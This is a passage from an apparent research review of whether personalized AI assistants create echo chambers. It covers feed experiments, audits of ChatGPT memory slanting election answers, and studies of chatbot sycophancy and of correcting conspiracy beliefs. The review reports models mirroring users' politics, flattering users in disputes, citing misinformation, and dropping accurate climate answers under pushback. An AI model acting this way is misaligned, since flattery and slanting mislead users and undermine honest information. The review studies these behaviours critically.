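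This is evidence that a feed can change people's opinions, but it hardly supports the idea of a filter bubble. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological ones, so by this measure the algorithm made their feeds less one-sided. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. If so, the two sides moved further apart on these issues but did not dislike each other more.

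The table keeps the three outcomes apart.

| Change to the feed | What people saw | Political opinions | Hostility to the other party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook: fewer like-minded posts for three months | Like-minded share of 36.2% instead of 53.7% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological order for three months | Different political content | No significant change | No significant change |
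| Copy of YouTube: slanted recommendations for 23 minutes | More videos from one side | Two small shifts, otherwise none | No consistent change |
| X: fewer or more hostile posts for one week | 91% fewer or 23% more | Not reported | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| X: algorithm on for seven weeks | More conservative posts, less news | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No significant change |
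| X: algorithm off for seven weeks | More news, fewer activists | No significant change | No significant change |
| Facebook, Reddit and X: five new rankings for six months | More constructive posts, news or surprising views | Not reported | 0.027 standard deviations lower |

### Clicks and purchases on Taobao

None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning from similar users. An older observational study of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao comes closer. In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note that recommendation lists usually combine a user's own past preferences with those of similar users. They collected five months of records from 86,192 users in 2019 and used the last three months. They compared 6,183 "followers", who clicked on something in at least 80% of the recommendation pages they saw, with 6,979 "ignorers",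 who did so in at most 20%.

Ge and colleagues found a tendency toward an echo chamber, by which they mean the reinforcement of a user's interests through repeated exposure to similar items. The tendency appeared in clicks and was weaker in purchases. To see whether tastes had narrowed, they gave every item an embedding, averaged the embeddings for each user's first 100 clicks and for her last 100, and checked whether users with similar tastes had formed tighter clusters. They did the same with blocks of ten purchases. They also checked whether the recommendations had become less varied.

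One explanation is that clicking is free, while people think harder before they spend money. If the same is true of assistants, a system could influence which answers the woman marks as helpful more than it influences what she does about her father. But there was also much less purchase data, with ten items per block and fewer than half as many users, so a real change would have been harder to detect.

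A more basic weakness of the comparison is that people chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have had tastes that were narrowing anyway. Ge and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study of an online music service, in which Hosanagar and colleagues concluded that personalization widened people's interests and gave them more in common with one another.

### The dispute over the null results

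Critics have raised several objections to the experiments that found no effect, most obviously that they were too short. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, an evaluation of Meta's 2020 studies, points out that changing the feed for a month and a half had an estimated effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1. If an effect of 0.03 recurred every month and a half and never faded, it would add up to 1.1 in less than five years. So the studies cannot rule out that social media contributed substantially to polarization, though the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt it.

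That arithmetic depends on effects accumulating, and there is little evidence so far that they do. Six months of treatment in Stray and colleagues' experiment had a slightly smaller effect than one week in Piccardi and colleagues', although the treatments differed. Nyhan and colleagues note that persuasion often fades, and they found no difference between new and long-standing Facebook users. Liu and colleagues defend their 23-minute exposure by pointing out that the median was 101 seconds in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade, many of which found strong effects.

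A related objection is that most users had spent years on Facebook by 2020, so the algorithm had already had whatever effect it was going to have on them. The best evidence for this is the experiment on X, where the algorithm affected only people who had not been using it. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people became less politically polarized after leaving Facebook altogether, which removed both the algorithm and the accounts they followed.

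But the people on X's chronological feed had chosen it. Only 24% of participants had done so, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Saturation also doesn't explain the results for hostile posts, because regular users of X responded about as much to seeing fewer of them as to seeing more.

The hardest objection to answer is that these experiments can miss effects on the whole population, because they compare people whose feeds differ but who live in the same society. Suppose a ranking algorithm rewards politicians for insults, and their harsher tone makes everyone 5 degrees colder toward the other party. Seeing the insults in her own feed makes one user another 1 degree colder. An experiment that changes only her feed would measure the 1 degree and miss the 5, because the control group hears the same politicians. Stray and colleagues acknowledge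 that their design cannot capture such effects. Nobody has measured whether a platform-wide change would reduce polarization by more than their experiment did, but they plausibly expect that it would, since less polarized users share less polarizing posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking.

Opinion surveys could also miss an early stage of polarization if like-minded groups separate before their opinions move apart. This tended to happen in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues when the system recommended posts by similarity of opinion.

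Finally, platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers, which Gauthier and colleagues list as a limitation of most work in this field. If a platform makes its feeds less inflammatory during a tense election, the control group sees the changed feed too, and the study will understate the usual algorithm's effect. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by running their own site and slanting its recommendations more than YouTube did.

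These objections mean that the experiments could have missed slow effects and effects on society as a whole. But they do not weaken the evidence against the claim that a one-sided feed quickly radicalizes the typical user, because the experiments were well able to test that claim.

### What carries over to assistants

Omissions are harder to notice in an assistant's answer than in a feed, because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while an assistant writes the answer itself. Facebook's usual algorithm still showed the median user about one post in seven from the other political side. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, users could still find hostile posts if they scrolled far enough. "We didn't remove anything", one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University's news site. If a daughter asks an assistant about moving her elderly father into a care home and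 the answer leaves out what he would lose, she can't scroll down to find it.

The sources of a pooled assistant's answers are also harder to judge, because it blends the preferences of similar users into one answer in its own voice. A user of X can see that a post comes from a political activist and can unfollow the account. But an assistant's user can ask for the opposing case and get it at once, which a feed doesn't allow.

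The amount of relevant material may also differ. People can easily scroll past one extra political post a day, but someone who asks an assistant about her father will read the whole answer and may act on it. The null results from Facebook may therefore be weak evidence about the effects of advice that people ask for.

The finding about hostility seems more likely to carry over to personalized assistants. If contempt for the other side matters more than not hearing from that side, an assistant that has learned its cluster's scorn for outsiders could do more harm than one that omits their views. Ordinary feedback might not correct this. Stray and colleagues' participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the extra news and the posts that defied stereotypes. A reward model trained on such reactions would score both lower, even though the extra news had made people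 less hostile.

Few of these studies can show whether learning from similar users caused any of these effects. X's algorithm favors posts that attract a lot of engagement, and it promoted conservative posts to Democrats and Republicans alike, so its effects could have come from popularity or from the platform's own slant. The experiments on hostile posts changed the content but left the platforms' personalization in place. On Taobao, data from similar users probably shaped the recommendations, but so did each shopper's own history. To isolate the effect of pooling similar users' data, researchers would need to compare two otherwise identical systems, one that fills gaps in each user's data using similar users and one that uses a random sample of users.

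## Do assistants give people the answers their group already favors?

ChatGPT's memory tilts its political answers slightly toward the user's party, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, which is run by a group at Princeton University. The project audited ChatGPT from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections. It recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, who installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. Some questions asked for information, such as how tariffs had affected the country or what had happened at a local rally. Others asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, or whom to vote for. Most earlier audits used a programming interface to question a model with no user history, so they could not detect any effect of memory.

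The extension submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). Neither model had information about which answers had used memory.

The researchers needed two answers per setting because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer with memory and an answer without it differ in slant by 0.6 points on average, while two answers in the same setting differ by 0.5 points. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference, and chance accounts for the rest. With one answer per setting, the researchers could not have separated the effect of memory from chance.

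In the real data, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure counts movement in either direction. Movement toward the user's own party averaged 0.10 standard deviations. If memory affected Democrats and Republicans equally, it would move their answers about a sixth of a point further apart.

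The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and it changed most on questions about the news. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

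Some answers changed much more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, got a neutral answer (a score of 0) without memory. With memory, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio, who was mainly worried about the cost of prescription drugs, got an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Both answers moved toward the user's party, but the Republican's became neutral on the judges' scale.

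The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The audit may also understate total personalization, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

ChatGPT had to rely on the participants' earlier conversations because it never saw what they told the researchers about their politics. If a woman had once written that she always votes Democratic, ChatGPT could have mirrored her. If she had only mentioned teaching at a university, it could have stereotyped her by guessing her politics from her job. The audit cannot distinguish mirroring from stereotyping. Users may also not know what information ChatGPT has about them. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked.

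### A single remembered sentence

An experiment can separate mirroring from stereotyping if the researcher writes the AI's memories. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, software built for this purpose. It runs an AI agent and lets a researcher change one component, such as the memory, while keeping everything else fixed.

Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterms. For each question, their search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. In each trial, the model had either no memory of the user or one of nine short memories. Repeating each combination ten times gave 3,000 trials.

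Hagar scored the political balance of the first three articles each answer cited. The score is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number cited, so it runs from −1 to 1.

| What the model remembered | Change compared with no memory | What this tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user is a Republican | 0.125 to the right | Mirroring |
| The user is a Democrat | 0.035 to the left, not significant | Mirroring |
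| The user distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the midterms' integrity | 0.123 to the right; 6.3 percentage points more answers cited misinformation | Mirroring |
| The user likes a certain publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 | Mirroring |
| The user is a college professor | 0.04 to the left, not significant | Stereotyping |
| The user is a real estate broker | 0.03 to the left, not significant | Stereotyping |
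| The user keeps a houseplant | No detectable change | Neither (a placebo) |

The Republican memory shifted the models' citations as much as replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers would. The Democratic memory had a smaller effect, possibly because the citations already leaned left without any memory and had less room to shift further.

Party is a borderline case of stereotyping. A woman who calls herself a Republican has stated a political allegiance, but the model still has to infer from that label what she thinks about election fraud. Occupation is a clearer test. Professors are among the most Democratic occupations in the United States and real estate brokers among the most Republican, so if the models had inferred politics from work, the broker's sources should have moved to the right. Instead, both occupations moved the sources slightly to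 the left, by nearly the same amount. Hagar treats this comparison as exploratory, but the broker's result is precise enough to rule out a shift close to as large as the one for Republicans.

The increase in misinformation came mainly from one model. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of answers without a memory and in 54% with a memory of the user's distrust. The three OpenAI models never cited one. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. The Claude models also typically cited six or seven of the ten articles, so their users would still have seen other sources. The memory combined distrust of the media with a suspicion about the election, and the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

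The sources changed clearly in the experiment but little in the Princeton audit. This may be because Hagar's agent is not a commercial product, and real memories build up over many conversations.

### Following the user's stated views

Other experiments also find that models respond far more to political views than to demographic labels. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short biographies of fictional users, followed by questions from national election surveys. The biographies independently varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. The answers given to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on a five-point scale. Depending on the model, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the variation that the other attributes left unexplained. Each of the other attributes explained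 less than 2%.

A model told that its user is a young Black conservative therefore gives her much the same answers as it gives any other conservative. Its answers match her stated ideology and largely don't reflect how people of her age and race tend to vote.

The models also responded to political signals in the question itself. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the answer favored in 16.9% of pairs for models with public parameters and 4.2% for closed models. Turning memory off would not prevent this, because users' wording signals their politics.

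Even a neutrally worded question from a stranger may contain a cue. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

| How the person asking introduced themselves | Answers closer to Democrats' |
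| --- | --- |
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| As a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| As a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A finer measure compares the full spread of answers with the survey results. On that measure, the conservative introduction moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected the models were already adapting to a presumed auditor. When asked what answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. When asked to describe that person, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. The answers hardly changed when the person introduced themselves as an academic auditor.

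So an audit that gives a model no information about the user partly measures how much the model adjusts its answers to suit the auditor it infers is asking. But a model's description of what someone wants to hear may not reflect how it produces its answers. A model that starts on the left also has less room to move further left, which could explain some of the difference between the two introductions. Models don't always move more easily to the right, either. In the experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, questions framed to favor the side that liberals tend to support moved answers by 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while questions framed to favor the other side moved them by 0.23.

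*Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* found that the much older ChatGPT-3.5 already tended to make more positive statements about left-leaning politicians when it knew that the user leaned left.

### Two weeks of real conversations

People rarely tell an assistant their ideology outright, so experiments that do may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 queries on average. The researchers then compared how models answered new questions with and without each student's history.

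Students rated how well the political explanations reflected their views. The history raised these ratings only when the model could infer those views, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. By the students' own judgment, GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71% of them at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. A model cannot mirror views it hasn't inferred, so ordinary conversations about homework and recipes may protect many users from this effect.

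The other test used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. A short profile drawn from the student's conversations made three models more likely to take the storyteller's side, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

However, some models also became more agreeable after being given artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user. The increase was 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's view that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. This kind of sycophancy doesn't depend on the user's values, so it would not by itself give different groups different answers.

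*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* presents PRISK, a framework that compares a model's answers with and without a user profile and past conversations. Some of the profiles include a philosophical preference, and the user asks the model to assess a philosopher. When the researchers reversed that preference and left the rest of the profile unchanged, 94.8% of the responses also reversed.

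One fictional student loved holism, disliked reductionism, and was worried about a parent's addiction. When the student asked for an evaluation of the philosopher Patricia Churchland, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the student's own opinion and used the parent's addiction as a real-world example of why holistic thinking matters.

### Guessing one opinion from another

In the care-home example, the assistant used preferences the woman had stated to infer a view she had not. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested something similar with ChatGPT. They gave two new accounts opposing views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without mentioning a party. Getting ChatGPT to remember these views took some effort. Repeating the statements ten times left nothing in memory, and one view on abortion took eight messages to store. They then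 asked eight questions on other subjects.

The answers matched the politics implied by each account's views. The account with typically Republican views got more answers that mentioned the economy and local concerns, while the account with typically Democratic views got more that mentioned democracy and global concerns. The study used one account per persona for the memory test and compared the answers mostly by close reading, so it shows that answers can follow a user's implied politics but not how often they do.

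*AI Pandering* describes a related audit of ChatGPT and Grok, in which language models played users with political personas but never stated an ideology. In multi-turn conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint 60% to 90% of the time. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics. Moving toward an opinion the user has expressed is mirroring, even if she never names her ideology, but choosing news sources for her requires a guess about what people like her read.

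Such guesses are the closest thing in these studies to similarity-based pooling. Both rely on the fact that people who hold one opinion often hold another. But a language model can learn which opinions go together from its training text, without any records of other users' choices. So Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's result is better described as stereotyping based on a political group that the model inferred.

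### Useful options that never appear

An answer can also fit a group by leaving things out. To measure this, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* combined 50 fictional users with 100 requests for advice. For each request, it pooled the suggestions from all the personalized answers, which gave about 20 distinct options. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each user. Human annotators checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with about 84% of them.

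An option counts as excluded for a user if it would be useful to her and the assistant leaves it out. The attribute exclusion rate compares people who have some attribute with people who don't:

attribute exclusion rate = share of people with the attribute for whom the option is excluded − share of people without it for whom the option is excluded

Suppose ten of the 50 users are in poor health, and all 50 ask about ways to earn extra money. Consulting would be useful to eight of the ten, but the assistant fails to mention it to six of those eight. It would also be useful to 36 of the 40 healthy users, and the assistant fails to mention it to 12 of those. The assistant therefore leaves out a useful option for 60% of the users in poor health and 30% of the healthy users, and the attribute exclusion rate is the difference, 30 percentage points. An omission counts only if the option would have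 been useful, so not suggesting furniture moving to someone with a bad back does not count.

Across all 13 models, personalized answers contained far fewer of the useful options. The table gives the averages and human annotators' ratings of the answers' usefulness on a five-point scale.

| What the model had | Useful options included | Usefulness rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | 81.3% | 4.6 |
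| The user's profile | 43.5% | 4.5 |
| Relevant past conversations | 55.0% | 4.4 |
| Both | 39.6% | 4.3 |

The answers left out about half of the useful options, yet the annotators rated them almost as highly. People judge an answer by what it contains, so they may not notice that options are missing. Or five well-chosen suggestions may serve someone as well as fifteen. The measure counts every omitted option as a loss, even though personalization is partly meant to shorten the list.

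The size of the drop is also uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. When given both a profile and past conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 included 30.6% of useful options in the main results but 62.5% in a later check that appears to have used the same settings.

The omissions matter for stereotyping if they follow group lines. The paper defines the attribute exclusion rate carefully but reports only a few example values for individual users, without naming the attribute, and gives no average across models. Its main evidence on groups comes from one request, about common kinds of side income. Suggestions for users aged 22 or under tended to include online surveys and small digital tasks and to leave out professional work. Women got more suggestions about selling crafts or freelance photography and fewer about higher-tier careers. People in poor physical health heard less about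 consulting.

These patterns match familiar stereotypes, but the evidence for them is weak. The comparison counted how often each group got each option without accounting for whether the option was useful to that group. A teenager, for example, may have little use for advice on consulting. The comparison also tested 42 options for each attribute, so at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about two significant differences per attribute. Because each profile described a whole person, the young people were often also students or had little money. Varying one attribute at a time, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did, would show which of these the models responded to.

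If the pattern does hold up, models stereotype more when giving practical advice than when answering political questions. This is plausible because a user's age or health is often relevant to advice about her life, so it makes sense for a model to use it, but the model can easily rely on it too much. An assistant told that the woman in the care-home example is a daughter might discuss how she could care for her father and never suggest that her brother do it. Audits of political slant would miss this omission.

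### No test of pooling

Each of these studies changes the information the model has about one person, whether a sentence, a biography or that person's past conversations. None of them changes the data from other people, so they don't test pooling data across users.

The studies show that groups can get different answers even when an assistant doesn't pool data across users. If an assistant mirrors each Republican separately, Republicans as a group will get answers further to the right, even though no information passes between them. An audit that compares the average Democrat with the average Republican would show the same pattern whether the slant came from each user's own views, from a stereotype or from a cluster of similar users.

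People who disagree with their own party would be more informative. A Republican who supports abortion rights, for example, might have told her assistant so. Mirroring would move its answers on abortion toward her view, stereotyping would move them toward her party's, and pooling would move them toward the view of users who had rated answers as she did, which might be neither. The Princeton researchers asked participants about their ideology and voting plans as well as their party, so they may be able to check whether ChatGPT follows the person or the party when the two differ. To check for pooling, they would need to know which other users, if any, the system had matched each participant with.

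## Do people's views harden when an assistant agrees with them?

An assistant can give different groups different answers without driving them apart, because the answers may not influence them. Agreeable answers create echo chambers only if they make people more certain or more extreme, or keep them from changing their minds when they otherwise would have. Researchers have tested this mostly by instructing a chatbot to agree or disagree and assigning people to it at random. Because the instruction determines whether the chatbot agrees, the results are relevant to any assistant that agrees with its user, whether through mirroring, stereotyping or pooling.

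### Liked more, but less persuasive

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The topics included higher taxes on the rich, quotas for women in leadership, and animal experiments. They instructed the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants gave their opinions before and after the chat, and also rated the model.

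People preferred models that shared their opinions. For each standard deviation of closer agreement, trust was 0.22 standard deviations higher, perceived competence 0.19 higher and satisfaction 0.16 higher. These effects were small, but matching the model's personality to the user's did not help.

Participants also rated the models that agreed with them as more persuasive, although the models that disagreed changed more minds. On a five-point scale, opinions moved an average of about 0.2 points toward the model's side, and people who initially disagreed with the model moved further.

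Regression to the mean may explain part of that difference. Someone who gives an unusually strong answer once tends to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. This drift looks like persuasion after a chat with a disagreeing model, and it can hide any hardening after a chat with an agreeing one. The experiment had no comparison group that chatted about something else, so we don't know how large the drift was.

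### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

In the first of two earlier experiments on what people search for, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) asked 115 people to research a disputed policy, such as universal health care, and write a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary list of search results and others used a chatbot. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, with nearly equal numbers for and against, yet people who used the chatbot asked more questions that favored their own side. In the second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that reinforced the user's view increased this tendency.

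Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured changes in opinion in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first experiment divided 1,083 Americans into four groups. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to validate one group's views and challenge another's, and gave it no special instructions for the third. The fourth group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and health care.

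Brief chats with validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chats with challenging ones had the opposite effect. Yet people considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. People's views hardened mainly because of one-sided facts, although validation was the main reason they enjoyed the chats.

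However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the chatbots without special instructions, which are closest to what people normally use, had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

People's judgments of their own behavior may be easier to shift. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and they were less willing to repair the relationship. When people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, the difference in how right they felt was about 62%.

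In the imagined disputes, the comparison chatbot had instructions to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. This makes these numbers hard to interpret, because sycophancy may have made people surer of themselves, or criticism may have made them less sure. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the study cannot show how either group would have felt without a chatbot.

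Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a slower harm, stated in their paper's title: *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. On moral questions, where correction comes mostly from other people, this could matter more than the effect of any single chat.

A chatbot can also make people overconfident without flattering them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and a player guesses "rising even numbers". If a chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit her guess, such as 8, 10, 12, she becomes more confident and never learns that 3, 7, 20 also fits the rule.

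In an experiment where 557 participants tried to guess a rule, an ordinary language model inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who got examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. A pooled assistant could similarly inflate the confidence of a woman who favors a care home if it told her only about families who were glad they had chosen one.

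### Sycophantic advice that narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment suggests the opposite. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided on their own or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

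The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when deciding alone, people who lean toward generosity give a stranger $2.00 and the others give $0.80, and that gifts have a standard deviation of $1.00. The average effect would narrow the gap from $1.20 to $0.98.

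With a chatbot instructed to be even more supportive, the gap was about the same as with no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push people apart.

One explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and gave more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users allow for the slant. If a user knows that her chatbot usually offers three arguments for her view and one against, she can treat an answer with three for and three against as evidence against her view. But this is hard to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people consider sycophantic chatbots unbiased.

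People can also come to disagree less without correcting any mistakes. Everyone in the experiment talked to one of two OpenAI models, so where a decision had no right answer, the advice may have pulled both sides toward the models' leanings. If each cluster had its own model, the same effect could bring members of a cluster closer together while leaving the clusters as far apart as before.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

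*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that chatbots can correct beliefs. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence tailored to that person, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64. The effect was still there two months later, and it also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

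*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who also worked on the Facebook experiments, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

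Other studies have extended it:

- *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people, which indicates that the effect does not depend on knowing that the messenger is an AI.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the method on new theories, first in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and later after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that it worked on these emerging theories too.
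- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that among people who had disliked Jews at the start, the dialogues also made attitudes toward Jews more favorable.

*Just the facts* compared eight versions of the dialogues with 1,297 people to find out why they work. The dialogues still weakened beliefs after most changes to the conversation, and the paper concludes that facts account for most of the effect. Some beliefs weakened even in a version where the model had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. One participant's belief fell from 83 to 39 in that version, but another's fell only from 100 to 99.

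### The same model can mislead or correct

These chatbots corrected people because researchers had set them up to do so. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 participants each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and the researchers did not find that arguing against the theory was consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative.

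A later correction could undo the damage, however, and telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

But an assistant that starts out accurate may not stay accurate if the user objects. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. Accurate answers may also be less convincing to the people who most need them. Wang (2026) found in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* that Americans who already accepted the scientific consensus on climate change considered ChatGPT's answers more credible.

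### Facts, policies and values

The experiments measured different kinds of views, which explains some of the apparent conflict between them.

| Experiment | What it measured | Comparison | Last measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eder and colleagues | Policy opinions | A model that argued the other side | Same session |
| Rathje and colleagues | Policy opinions | A chat about cats and dogs | Same session |
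| Cheng and colleagues | Moral judgments of one's own behavior | A chatbot that was not sycophantic | Same session |
| Batista and Griffiths | Guesses about a factual rule | Examples chosen without regard to the guess | Same session |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, some of them moral | No chat | Same session |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Factual beliefs | A chat about something unrelated | Two months later |

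The evidence for correction is stronger than the evidence for hardening, because the correction lasted and other researchers have reproduced it. But that evidence mostly concerns factual claims. If correction works mainly by giving people facts, there is little reason to expect the same success with what a daughter owes her father. She might change her mind about a care home after learning how residents fare there, but no fact settles how much of her own life she should give up.

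The same limit may apply to hardening, since Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts caused most of it. Cheng and colleagues' study comes closest to testing values, and it found that a short conversation affected whether people felt they were in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral decisions also involve values, and the advice narrowed disagreement on them about as much as on other decisions. Neither experiment tested whether people's general values changed or whether the effects lasted.

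A single session also cannot show whether an assistant keeps people from changing their minds over the years. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, ordinary chatbots left opinions unchanged, which counted as no effect, but chatbots that challenged people moderated their opinions. Someone who talks only to an agreeable assistant may therefore miss changes of mind that she would otherwise have had.

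### Ratings inside a like-minded group

Users prefer assistants that agree with them, which gives developers a reason to supply agreement, but only up to a point. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy. Companies may therefore have good reason to keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now, but little reason to make them more agreeable.

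Pooling could change this without any decision by the company. Suppose people comparing two answers choose the one that agrees with them 60% of the time. If the population is evenly split on an issue, each answer wins half the comparisons, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices scores them equally. In a cluster where nine out of ten people hold the same view, the answer that supports it wins 58% of the time and scores about 0.3 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. A model tuned to that cluster's scores would lean toward the majority's view, even for the one member in ten who disagrees.

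## Is the shared baseline neutral?

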